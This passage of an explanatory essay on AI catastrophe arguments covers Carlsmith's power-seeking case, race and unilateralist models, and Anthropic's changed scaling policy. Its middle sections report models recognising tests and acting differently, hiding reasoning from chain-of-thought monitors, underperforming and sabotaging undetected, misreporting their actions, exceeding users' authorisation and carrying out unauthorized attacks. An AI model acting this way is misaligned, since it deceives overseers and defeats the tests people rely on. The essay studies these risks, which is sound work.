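Carlsmith agrees with much of what Pinker and LeCun say about incentives. If nobody can stop house-cleaning robots from killing people's cats, he expects companies to have trouble selling the robots, and he does not expect many cats to die. Companies have good reason to avoid selling dangerous products. Boeing, for example, lost about $20 billion in direct costs from the crashes of its 737 MAX.

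But those incentives eliminate only the systems that visibly misbehave. The remaining systems include aligned ones and flawed ones that perform well in every test. Carlsmith suspects that the flawed ones will be easier to build, much as an email program is easier to write than a secure email program. Many customers will be satisfied with a system that earns them a fortune for three years before anything goes wrong.

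Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. Scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and plan a winning election campaign, but they don't care about helping anyone, and some would seize power if it got them more food. If a pandemic broke out, they could design a vaccine quickly, and Carlsmith thinks the pressure to use them would be very strong. He also thinks each success would make it harder to refuse the next request.

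The scientists in this story know roughly what they are dealing with, so their error is no longer purely an honest one. Carlsmith's third claim covers both developers misled by the tests and developers who suspect a problem but want the vaccine anyway. Better tests would help the first group much more than the second.

In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of this claim at only 40 percent. He reasoned that a system has to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, and that its makers can limit its powers. He thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems, and thought that only a rather particular kind of system could deceive people successfully. It would have to care about the long term, benefit from being released, and escape notice even though people were looking for deception.

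Carlsmith has since become more worried, and in May 2022 he added a note that put his estimate above 10 percent. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. This estimate has no end date, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. He wrote it when he was about to join Anthropic to help decide how its model Claude should behave, and he expected to accept shares in the company, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the risk.

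In the same essay, Carlsmith says that no company, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have less capable AI systems work out how to control the more capable ones. This is close to Good's hope in 1965 that the machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. Carlsmith spent much of a year on the plan and came away more pessimistic.

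### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think loss of control is close to certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone, however good its makers' intentions are.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same facts about training as Carlsmith. Developers grow an AI system rather than design it, so they cannot choose what it ends up wanting. Evolution favored human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants now buy sweeteners that contain almost no energy, which nobody looking at those ancestors would have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with equally strange objectives, hardly any of which would leave room for people. It would have a reason to remove people even if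 it did not hate them, because they would be using resources that it could use for something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even careful engineers could lose control, because they can test a system only while it is too weak to defeat humanity. What matters is how it behaves once it is strong enough. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can check as often as they like on the ground but cannot fetch back after launch. If the first real trial fails, nobody will be left to correct the design. In Carlsmith's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares put the last four claims close to 100 percent.

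Clara Collier criticized the book in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk. Her main objection is that the single trial depends on a sudden jump from systems too weak to be dangerous to systems too strong to stop. Yudkowsky had argued in earlier writing that recursive self-improvement would produce such a jump, but Collier thinks the book relies on it without properly making the case. If abilities grow gradually instead, researchers can learn from systems that are nearly dangerous.

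This is a serious problem for the claim of near certainty. The comparison with evolution is also weaker than the book needs because developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce something in particular and can change the training if they see they aren't getting it, as Carlsmith also points out. But Carlsmith's argument survives Collier's objection because it does not need a sudden jump. Many flawed systems could each gain a little power over several years. Gradual progress helps only if people can learn from weaker systems what stronger ones will do, and recent research casts some doubt on that.

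### Can AI systems tell when people are testing them?

When Carlsmith wrote in 2021, the idea that AI systems could recognize when they were being tested was mostly speculation. Researchers now measure this ability and call it *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two early results from 2025. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20 to 80 percent over the course of its training.

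Li and colleagues gave twelve models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions to see whether the models could tell them apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest. Some of this may reflect writing style, since every model used as a judge tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more realistic, and the researchers had to correct for that. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect tests better.

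A model that recognizes a test often gives no sign of it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internals are open to inspection. A simple calculation on each model's internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no awareness of a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. The calculation may partly reflect the difference between exam questions and casual chat. Still, if a model doesn't mention being tested, testers cannot assume it is unaware of the test.

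A model that can recognize a test when asked does not necessarily behave better because of it. The best-known evidence on whether recognizing tests affects behavior comes from a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, and the rate of such actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But they also found that models misbehaved less when their reasoning mentioned a test, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognizing tests. Li and colleagues cite further experiments in which suppressing the internal signs of test awareness changed how safely models behaved.

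Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator once declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. The decision was careful and sensible, but it did not establish whether the model was safe.

### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model's behavior in tests is an uncertain guide, developers can also read its *chain of thought*, the notes it writes while working out an answer. Many of the findings above came from those notes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

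OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, acknowledges that the new model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its notes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected too.

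OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also says that Astra seemed better aligned overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. That is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of better alignment if the model has also become better at avoiding them.

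Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a related worry about the model's design, a "looped" version of the usual neural network. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. They did not claim that the technique had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to read.

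### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release its next-generation model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but on September 28 it said that it had shelved the release because of its own test results (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorized without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

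This is good evidence for Pinker's side. A company with a lot of money at stake tested its product, found a fault and held the product back. The decision is more impressive because the model was in some ways an improvement.

The case also supports Carlsmith, since OpenAI discovered the fault after it had already built the model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. Those two changes may well be connected. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from unauthorized action, and customers want an assistant that doesn't give up halfway. Alignment also did not improve steadily between versions, since OpenAI had reported better alignment in GPT-6 Astra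 only weeks earlier.

OpenAI had not yet found the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company would investigate, keep the same base model for future versions, and use training that rewards the correct behavior. This training may fix the fault, but if the people or programs giving the rewards cannot check everything the model did, it may also teach the model to write reports that satisfy them, as the earlier system learned to imitate grasping.

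Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, were less reassuring than the company's own. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated cybersecurity work before its release, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed an unauthorized attack by tampering with software that the target relied on, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes noted in its reasoning that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway.

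The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved this way partly because it recognized the simulation. If so, the figure might understate how safe the model is in real use. That would mean evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better, so testers would not know which way to correct their results.

### Learning from failures

The natural reply is that engineers have always learned from failures, and that AI developers are doing so now. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to cause trouble before stronger ones do. He also expects accidents to lead to recalls, new laws and better methods, which could well be enough to avert a catastrophe. This is one of his main reasons for giving the fourth claim a probability of 65 percent rather than a higher one. Nearly everything researchers know about evaluation awareness comes from models that showed detectable signs of it and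 did little harm. OpenAI lost a product launch because of GPT-6.1 Astra's failure, and its engineers can now study the model at leisure.

The counter-reply is that this method works only if people survive the accidents, as it did in Pinker's statistics. When a bridge collapses or a rocket explodes, the damage is limited and does not spread. An engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread, and becomes harder to contain as it does. Carlsmith thinks that a capable system seeking power would be more like the virus, because it could copy itself and would work against the people trying to stop it. He argues that a facility storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone would need to withstand a nuclear attack, a standard nobody applies to bridges. His 2025 essay describes the control of superintelligence as a field that "does not allow for empirical iteration on safety-critical failures".

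How much this matters depends on whether the survivable failures resemble the fatal one. If they do, people can learn from each model they shelve and make the next one safer, and Carlsmith's estimate is probably too high. He gives two reasons why such lessons might not be enough. AI that speeds up its own development could leave people too little time to apply them, and lessons learned on weak systems may not hold for strong ones. He compares the second problem to parents who get good at spotting their children's lies but are still unprepared for lies from a much cleverer adult.

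Engineers also cannot learn from failures they do not see. If developers correct every fault their tests reveal, the faults that remain will be those the tests miss, as Ofria found with his organisms. He eventually noticed because the organisms kept multiplying outside the test and he could count them. Developers would need a comparable way to check a released system without relying on the system's own account of what it has done.

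## The view that competition would drive sensible people to build it

People might build machines they could not control even if they knew the danger. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that work on superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, so a country that banned such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

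Vinge thought competition would weaken safeguards for the same reason. Designers could build strict rules into a machine's mind, but he expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so customers and armies would prefer the dangerous version. LeCun's comparison with brakes assumes instead that safeguards improve the product, as brakes improve a car, so no manufacturer gains by leaving them out. Vinge's safeguards are more like speed limiters on trucks. A haulage company that fits them will lose deliveries to one that does not, even if both want safer roads.

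Vinge gave little support for this claim. He gave no example of a ban that had failed, and the one law he mentioned, against making a machine like the human mind, came from fiction. He also accepted that people could still influence how the change began. Testing his claim requires specifying what each developer gains and risks by taking less care.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a *race*, a competition in which each developer gains by moving faster and taking less care than its rivals.

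Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of ability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. Each also chooses a level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. For example, a team with ability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with ability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

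A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is short if no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*, and one considers lowering its level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* on average, because the AI works with probability *s*, and the team then gains *e*, the difference in value to it between its own success and a rival's. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely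 by ε, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams, full enmity and µ at 1, the chance is 50 percent. With five teams it rises to 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so loses less by making a win more dangerous. The table gives results for other cases, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ still at 1.

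| Enmity | What each team knows | Disaster, two teams | Disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (1) | Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% |
| Full (1) | Its own ability | 67% | 83% |
| Full (1) | Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% |
| Half (0.5) | Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Half (0.5) | Its own ability | 56% | 72% |
| Half (0.5) | Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always helps, but knowledge of ability, surprisingly, makes things worse. Teams that know nothing about their ability all choose the same middling level of safety, but a team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by cutting corners. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the most able team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. With full enmity, a team 0.3 ahead of the runner-up can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because if it took more care, the runner-up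 could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. With half the enmity, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

The risk also depends on µ, which measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and no team takes precautions. If µ is 5, five teams that know nothing about their skill levels all choose complete safety, even with full enmity, because cutting corners would improve their chances too little. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

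Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, build trust and favor research in which taking risks gains little. Keeping abilities secret would reduce the danger in many cases, but they note that it also makes trust harder to build.

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of µ or *e*, and the model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. It also assumes that the teams understand the danger perfectly, which makes the result hard for Pinker and LeCun to dismiss. With two teams and full enmity, each team expects a payoff of 0.25 in the race, though each could expect 0.5 if both took full care. Both teams can see this, but neither can do better by being more careful alone.

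### Two companies and a choice

A smaller example shows how much developers' beliefs matter. Suppose two companies are building a powerful AI, and each can take care or race. The winner gets 10, the loser gets 2, and both get 0 if there is a disaster. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. The chance of disaster is 5 percent if both take care and 30 percent if anyone races.

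If both take care, each expects 5.7, which is 95 percent of 6, the average of 10 and 2. A lone racer expects 7, which is 70 percent of 10. The table's last column shows the same calculation with a 50 percent chance of disaster if anyone races.

| This company | Its rival | Payoff if racing brings a 30% risk | Payoff if racing brings a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | Takes care | 5.7 | 5.7 |
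| Races | Takes care | 7 | 5 |
| Takes care | Races | 1.4 | 1 |
| Races | Races | 4.2 | 3 |

At 30 percent, a company does better to race whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 7 rather than 5.7 if the rival holds back, and 4.2 rather than 1.4 if the rival races too. Both therefore race and get 4.2, although both would have preferred 5.7. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two people who choose sensibly and both end up worse off. The parents on the school run are in a similar position.

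If the risk from racing is 50 percent, a company whose rival takes care expects only 5 by racing, so it does better to take care as well. The game changes when the risk passes 43 percent, because a lone racer then expects less than 5.7.

The companies can act only on what they believe about the risk. If the true risk is 50 percent but both believe it is 30, they will race, each expecting a payoff of 4.2 when the true expected payoff is 3. If one believes the risk is 30 percent and the other believes it is 50, the first will race regardless. The second would prefer that both take care, but it can see that the first will race. By its own estimate, it would then get 3 by racing and 1 by taking care, so it races too, and a warning that convinces only one company does not stop either from racing.

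Even if both believe the higher figure, they are not safe. Once both are racing, neither wants to stop alone, because stopping alone yields 1 and continuing yields 3. To be safe, each needs to believe that racing is dangerous and that the other believes it too and will act on it.

The gap between winning and losing also matters. If the loser got 5 instead of 2, each company would get slightly more than 7 when both were careful, even at the original 30 percent, while a company that raced alone would still get 7. Agreeing to share the winnings could therefore remove the incentive to race against a careful rival, even if the companies learned nothing new about the danger. Low enmity has the same effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

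### The most optimistic developer

Developers in a race each want to win, but having too many people able to act can be a problem even when all of them want only what is best for everyone. In 1859, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, saying that a few could do little harm and would provide a touch of home. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

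In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use Austin as an example of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone. Each person estimates, with some random error, whether a step would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For AI developers who each have a 5 percent chance of making this mistake, that chance is about 40 percent with ten developers and 64 percent with twenty.

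As in Bengio's worry about one reckless person, one developer is enough to get the machine built, but here nobody has to be reckless. The developers' average opinion might be sound, but it doesn't decide the outcome, because if nine out of ten hold back, they cannot stop the tenth.

Bostrom and colleagues compare this with an auction in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimates the prize's value. Experienced bidders therefore bid less than they think the prize is worth. Similarly, a developer about to take a step that others could have taken should ask what those others know. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the evidence suggests any benefit, but each of four people should wait until the apparent benefit is one standard deviation above zero.

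The curse also works in reverse, because one member can block anything that needs everyone's agreement, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If a treaty to slow down AI development needs every developer's signature, the developer most optimistic about AI can block it.

The 40 percent figure assumes that the ten developers make their mistakes independently, but real developers read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all ten always judged alike, the chance would be only 5 percent, but a mistake would lead all ten to go ahead. The proposed remedy, which Bostrom and colleagues call a principle of conformity, is for people in this position to become less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not support the principle. Some valuable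 steps have certainly come from people who ignored a cautious majority. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but it is less persuasive where a mistake could be permanent.

The curse can also start a race. Suppose nine developers prefer to take care and the tenth honestly concludes that there is little danger. Once the tenth goes ahead, the others are in the position of the cautious company in the two-company game, and may race even though they have not changed their minds about the risk.

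### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people are too quick to assume they are in this kind of trap. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons is the better choice whatever the other side does, but this need not be true if the weapon may kill its owner. In her example, each builder loses 1, a lone builder takes 10 from the other side, and any building brings a 50 percent chance that everyone loses 10 instead. If the other side holds back, building means an expected loss of 1, so it is better not to build. If the other side builds, building too means an expected loss of 6, while holding back means an expected loss of 10. The best choice is to copy the other side, as in the two-company game at 50 percent.

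Grace also made a more complicated model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work helps the other side too. In one example, an AI that its makers failed to align has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of leaving humanity stuck with a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed, and a side that works only on safety cannot win. In the model, the other side still does best to work only on safety, because half of that work benefits the rival, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own. Most people would probably say that it should race instead. Grace says her models probably aren't very good but are better than the intuitions behind most talk of a race.

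The two-company game is open to the same criticism because it counts a disaster as 0, so the end of humanity is no worse than going home with nothing. If a disaster counts as −10, then even at a 30 percent risk a lone racer expects 4, while mutual care is worth 5.2, so neither company gains by racing alone. The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose a disaster again counts as 0, but one racer brings a 50 percent risk and two bring 90 percent. A company whose rival is racing would then expect 0.6 from racing too and 1 from holding back. Changing a few numbers can therefore favor caution in a game that seemed to push both companies to race.

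In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace wrote that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. She compared the race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that she had better sprint first because she would be more careful than he would.

Companies are racing to build such machines, and say so, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this does not prove that racing is in their interest. She imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same, though nobody is sure whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. She objects to people using the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and to excuse themselves from trying to reach an agreement.

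Grace is right that a race can rest on a mistake, but such a race is as dangerous as a rational one, and someone still has to persuade the racers that they are mistaken. Her argument also works better for people who think the danger is high. At a 10 percent risk, a lone racer in the two-company game gets 9, and a disaster would have to be scored below −66 for taking care to be the better choice. Someone who counts the deaths of everyone on Earth may well score it lower. A company that thinks mainly about its own money may not, because its losses are limited to what it has.

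Writing in TIME, Grace accepts much of this argument. She says that whether Meta beats Microsoft hardly matters to most people, but may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. Racing may therefore make sense for them and still be very bad for everyone else. If so, better information about the danger will help less than she hopes, and outsiders will have to change what the companies gain by winning.

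### Companies founded for fear of other companies' AI

The belief that AI was coming anyway and that careful people should build it influenced three of the leading AI companies. DeepMind had few rivals when it was founded in London in 2010, but its co-founder Shane Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Elon Musk invested early in the company and later said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

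Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman's reasoning was the same as Vinge's, but he added a conclusion about who should build it. That December, Altman, Musk and several others started OpenAI. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

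Anthropic followed in 2021. Landymore's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* describes Anthropic's founders as a splinter group from OpenAI who felt that the company had gone astray and wanted a renewed focus on safety. They were worried partly about OpenAI, which others had founded because they were worried about Google.

None of these people needed to be foolish or insincere, and fear was not their only motive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. But each new company added a team to the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with full enmity, µ at 1 and no knowledge of anyone's ability, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. The founders would answer that their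 team is more careful than the others, but in that model every team is equally willing to take care and competition alone determines how much care each takes, so a new company reduces the danger only if it can change the competition.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei believes that Anthropic can lead its rivals to adopt responsible practices. In his theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows that such practices are possible, and its rivals copy them because they compete for the same staff, customers and press coverage. He explains that the term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

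In the two-company game, the trap at 30 percent depends on the lone racer always winning. Suppose a reputation for care attracts enough good engineers for the careful company to win one time in four. The racer's payoff then falls from 7 to 5.6, slightly less than the 5.7 it would get if both took care. So the Race to the Top would only have to make racing a little less profitable, even if racing remained the quickest way to win.

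There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety practices. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar plans, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have used such plans as a foundation for regulation. That is quick for a voluntary practice. But publishing a plan costs much less than delaying a product, so companies may be more willing to copy a competitor's plan than its decision to delay.

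Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the theory. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has managed this imperfectly but well enough, and says it has often given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. His evidence comes largely from his own experience and concerns his own company. His argument also depends on a comparison with how the field would look without Anthropic, which nobody can check.

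Grace's thin-ice analogy is an objection to this reasoning, since her sprinter also trusts herself to be more careful than Bob. Rivals who copy Anthropic's safeguards may also have to match its speed, and they may follow Anthropic if it lowers its standards. Critics raised this last possibility in February 2026, when Anthropic changed the best-known promise in its policy.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

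The original policy listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before it had the safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote always contained an escape clause. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where another developer was about to pass one of the levels without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

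Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the pledge on February 24. The policy explains that overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told an interviewer that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Firstpost reports. He did not think unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were moving quickly. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

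Williams and Freund mention another reason. A company that must pause when its model reaches a certain level has a motive not to notice when it does. The new policy requires a public report on the risks every three to six months. Anthropic can now admit that a risk is high without having to stop work. This may make its reports more honest, but it also means the admission has fewer consequences for the company.

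Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has made a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

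These conditions closely resemble the results of the race model. A leading team can take as many precautions as its lead allows, and cautious companies can stay cautious if each knows that the others are. But neither condition covers a close race between several companies that differ in how careful they are, which Armstrong and colleagues found to be the most dangerous case. Anthropic will probably lack information about its rivals most of the time, and it says it will use its best judgment when it does.

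Landymore writes that the pledge was supposedly the whole point of the company. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and overall they came to think it better to be honest about the constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. They also argue that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for a collective solution, such as stronger regulation. Amodei proposed such legislation in November, after several companies, including his own, had slowed some of their work.

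Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, and the two-company game supports it. A company that takes care while its rival races gets a payoff of 1.4 and does not prevent the race. But Anthropic writes in its new policy that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected its rivals to behave badly, before they had done so in that way. Its rivals can read the policy and come to expect the same of Anthropic.

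Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is stronger than the policy's argument supports, because less careful developers could carry on without Anthropic if it stopped for that reason, just as they could if it paused.

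## The view that the risk would be worth taking

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Someone who agrees with him can accept that the machine might kill everyone and still think it sensible to go ahead, as the cook did with her restaurant. Whether that is foolish depends on how large the risk and the benefit are, and on whose lives are at stake.

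### Growth against a yearly chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models when the economic gains from AI would justify the risk. He assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, five times the US rate over the past 150 years, and that each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction. He admits that he made up the 1 percent figure. In the model, people can stop using AI at any time and, if they have survived, keep the wealth they have gained.

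Jones weighs wealth against survival by putting a value on a year of life. A typical American figure is $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing a year of life is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent, so it is worth the risk. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent a year, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, and people should not start at all.

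Even if the risk is only 1 percent, people should eventually stop taking it. As they get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them, and staying alive matters more by comparison. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, a 1 percent risk of death cancels the 10 percent gain from growth.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, although their chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 67 percent. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. They should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. If γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4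 years, when they have taken a 2 percent risk.

In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk at once, when they switch the AI on. Jones works out the highest risk they should accept, and also considers two possibilities. The AI might make consumption infinite immediately, or it might halve the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
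|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption is worth a risk of only 7.1 percent because well-being has a ceiling. If a year of life at today's standard of living scores 6, no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Someone who could get from 6 to 7 at once would accept a risk of up to one in seven, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide about half of that benefit anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to about 7 percent.

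The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling, because people are then risking years of life to gain more years of life. The acceptable risk therefore rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when the AI also halves the death rate. So the promise of wealth is a poor reason to take the risk unless γ is close to 1, and Jones finds the results for such values unappealing. Better medicine is a much stronger reason, if the AI can deliver it and there is no safer way to get it.

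Jones also points out that poor people have more to gain from growth than the rich, so they should accept more risk. By that reasoning, the wealthy founders and investors who fund AI should be among the most cautious people.

The model treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting until the AI is safer.

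### Surgery for a fatal condition

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for advanced heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is perfectly safe. A patient who refuses the operation will still die, only later, and about 170,000 people already die every day from causes other than AI.

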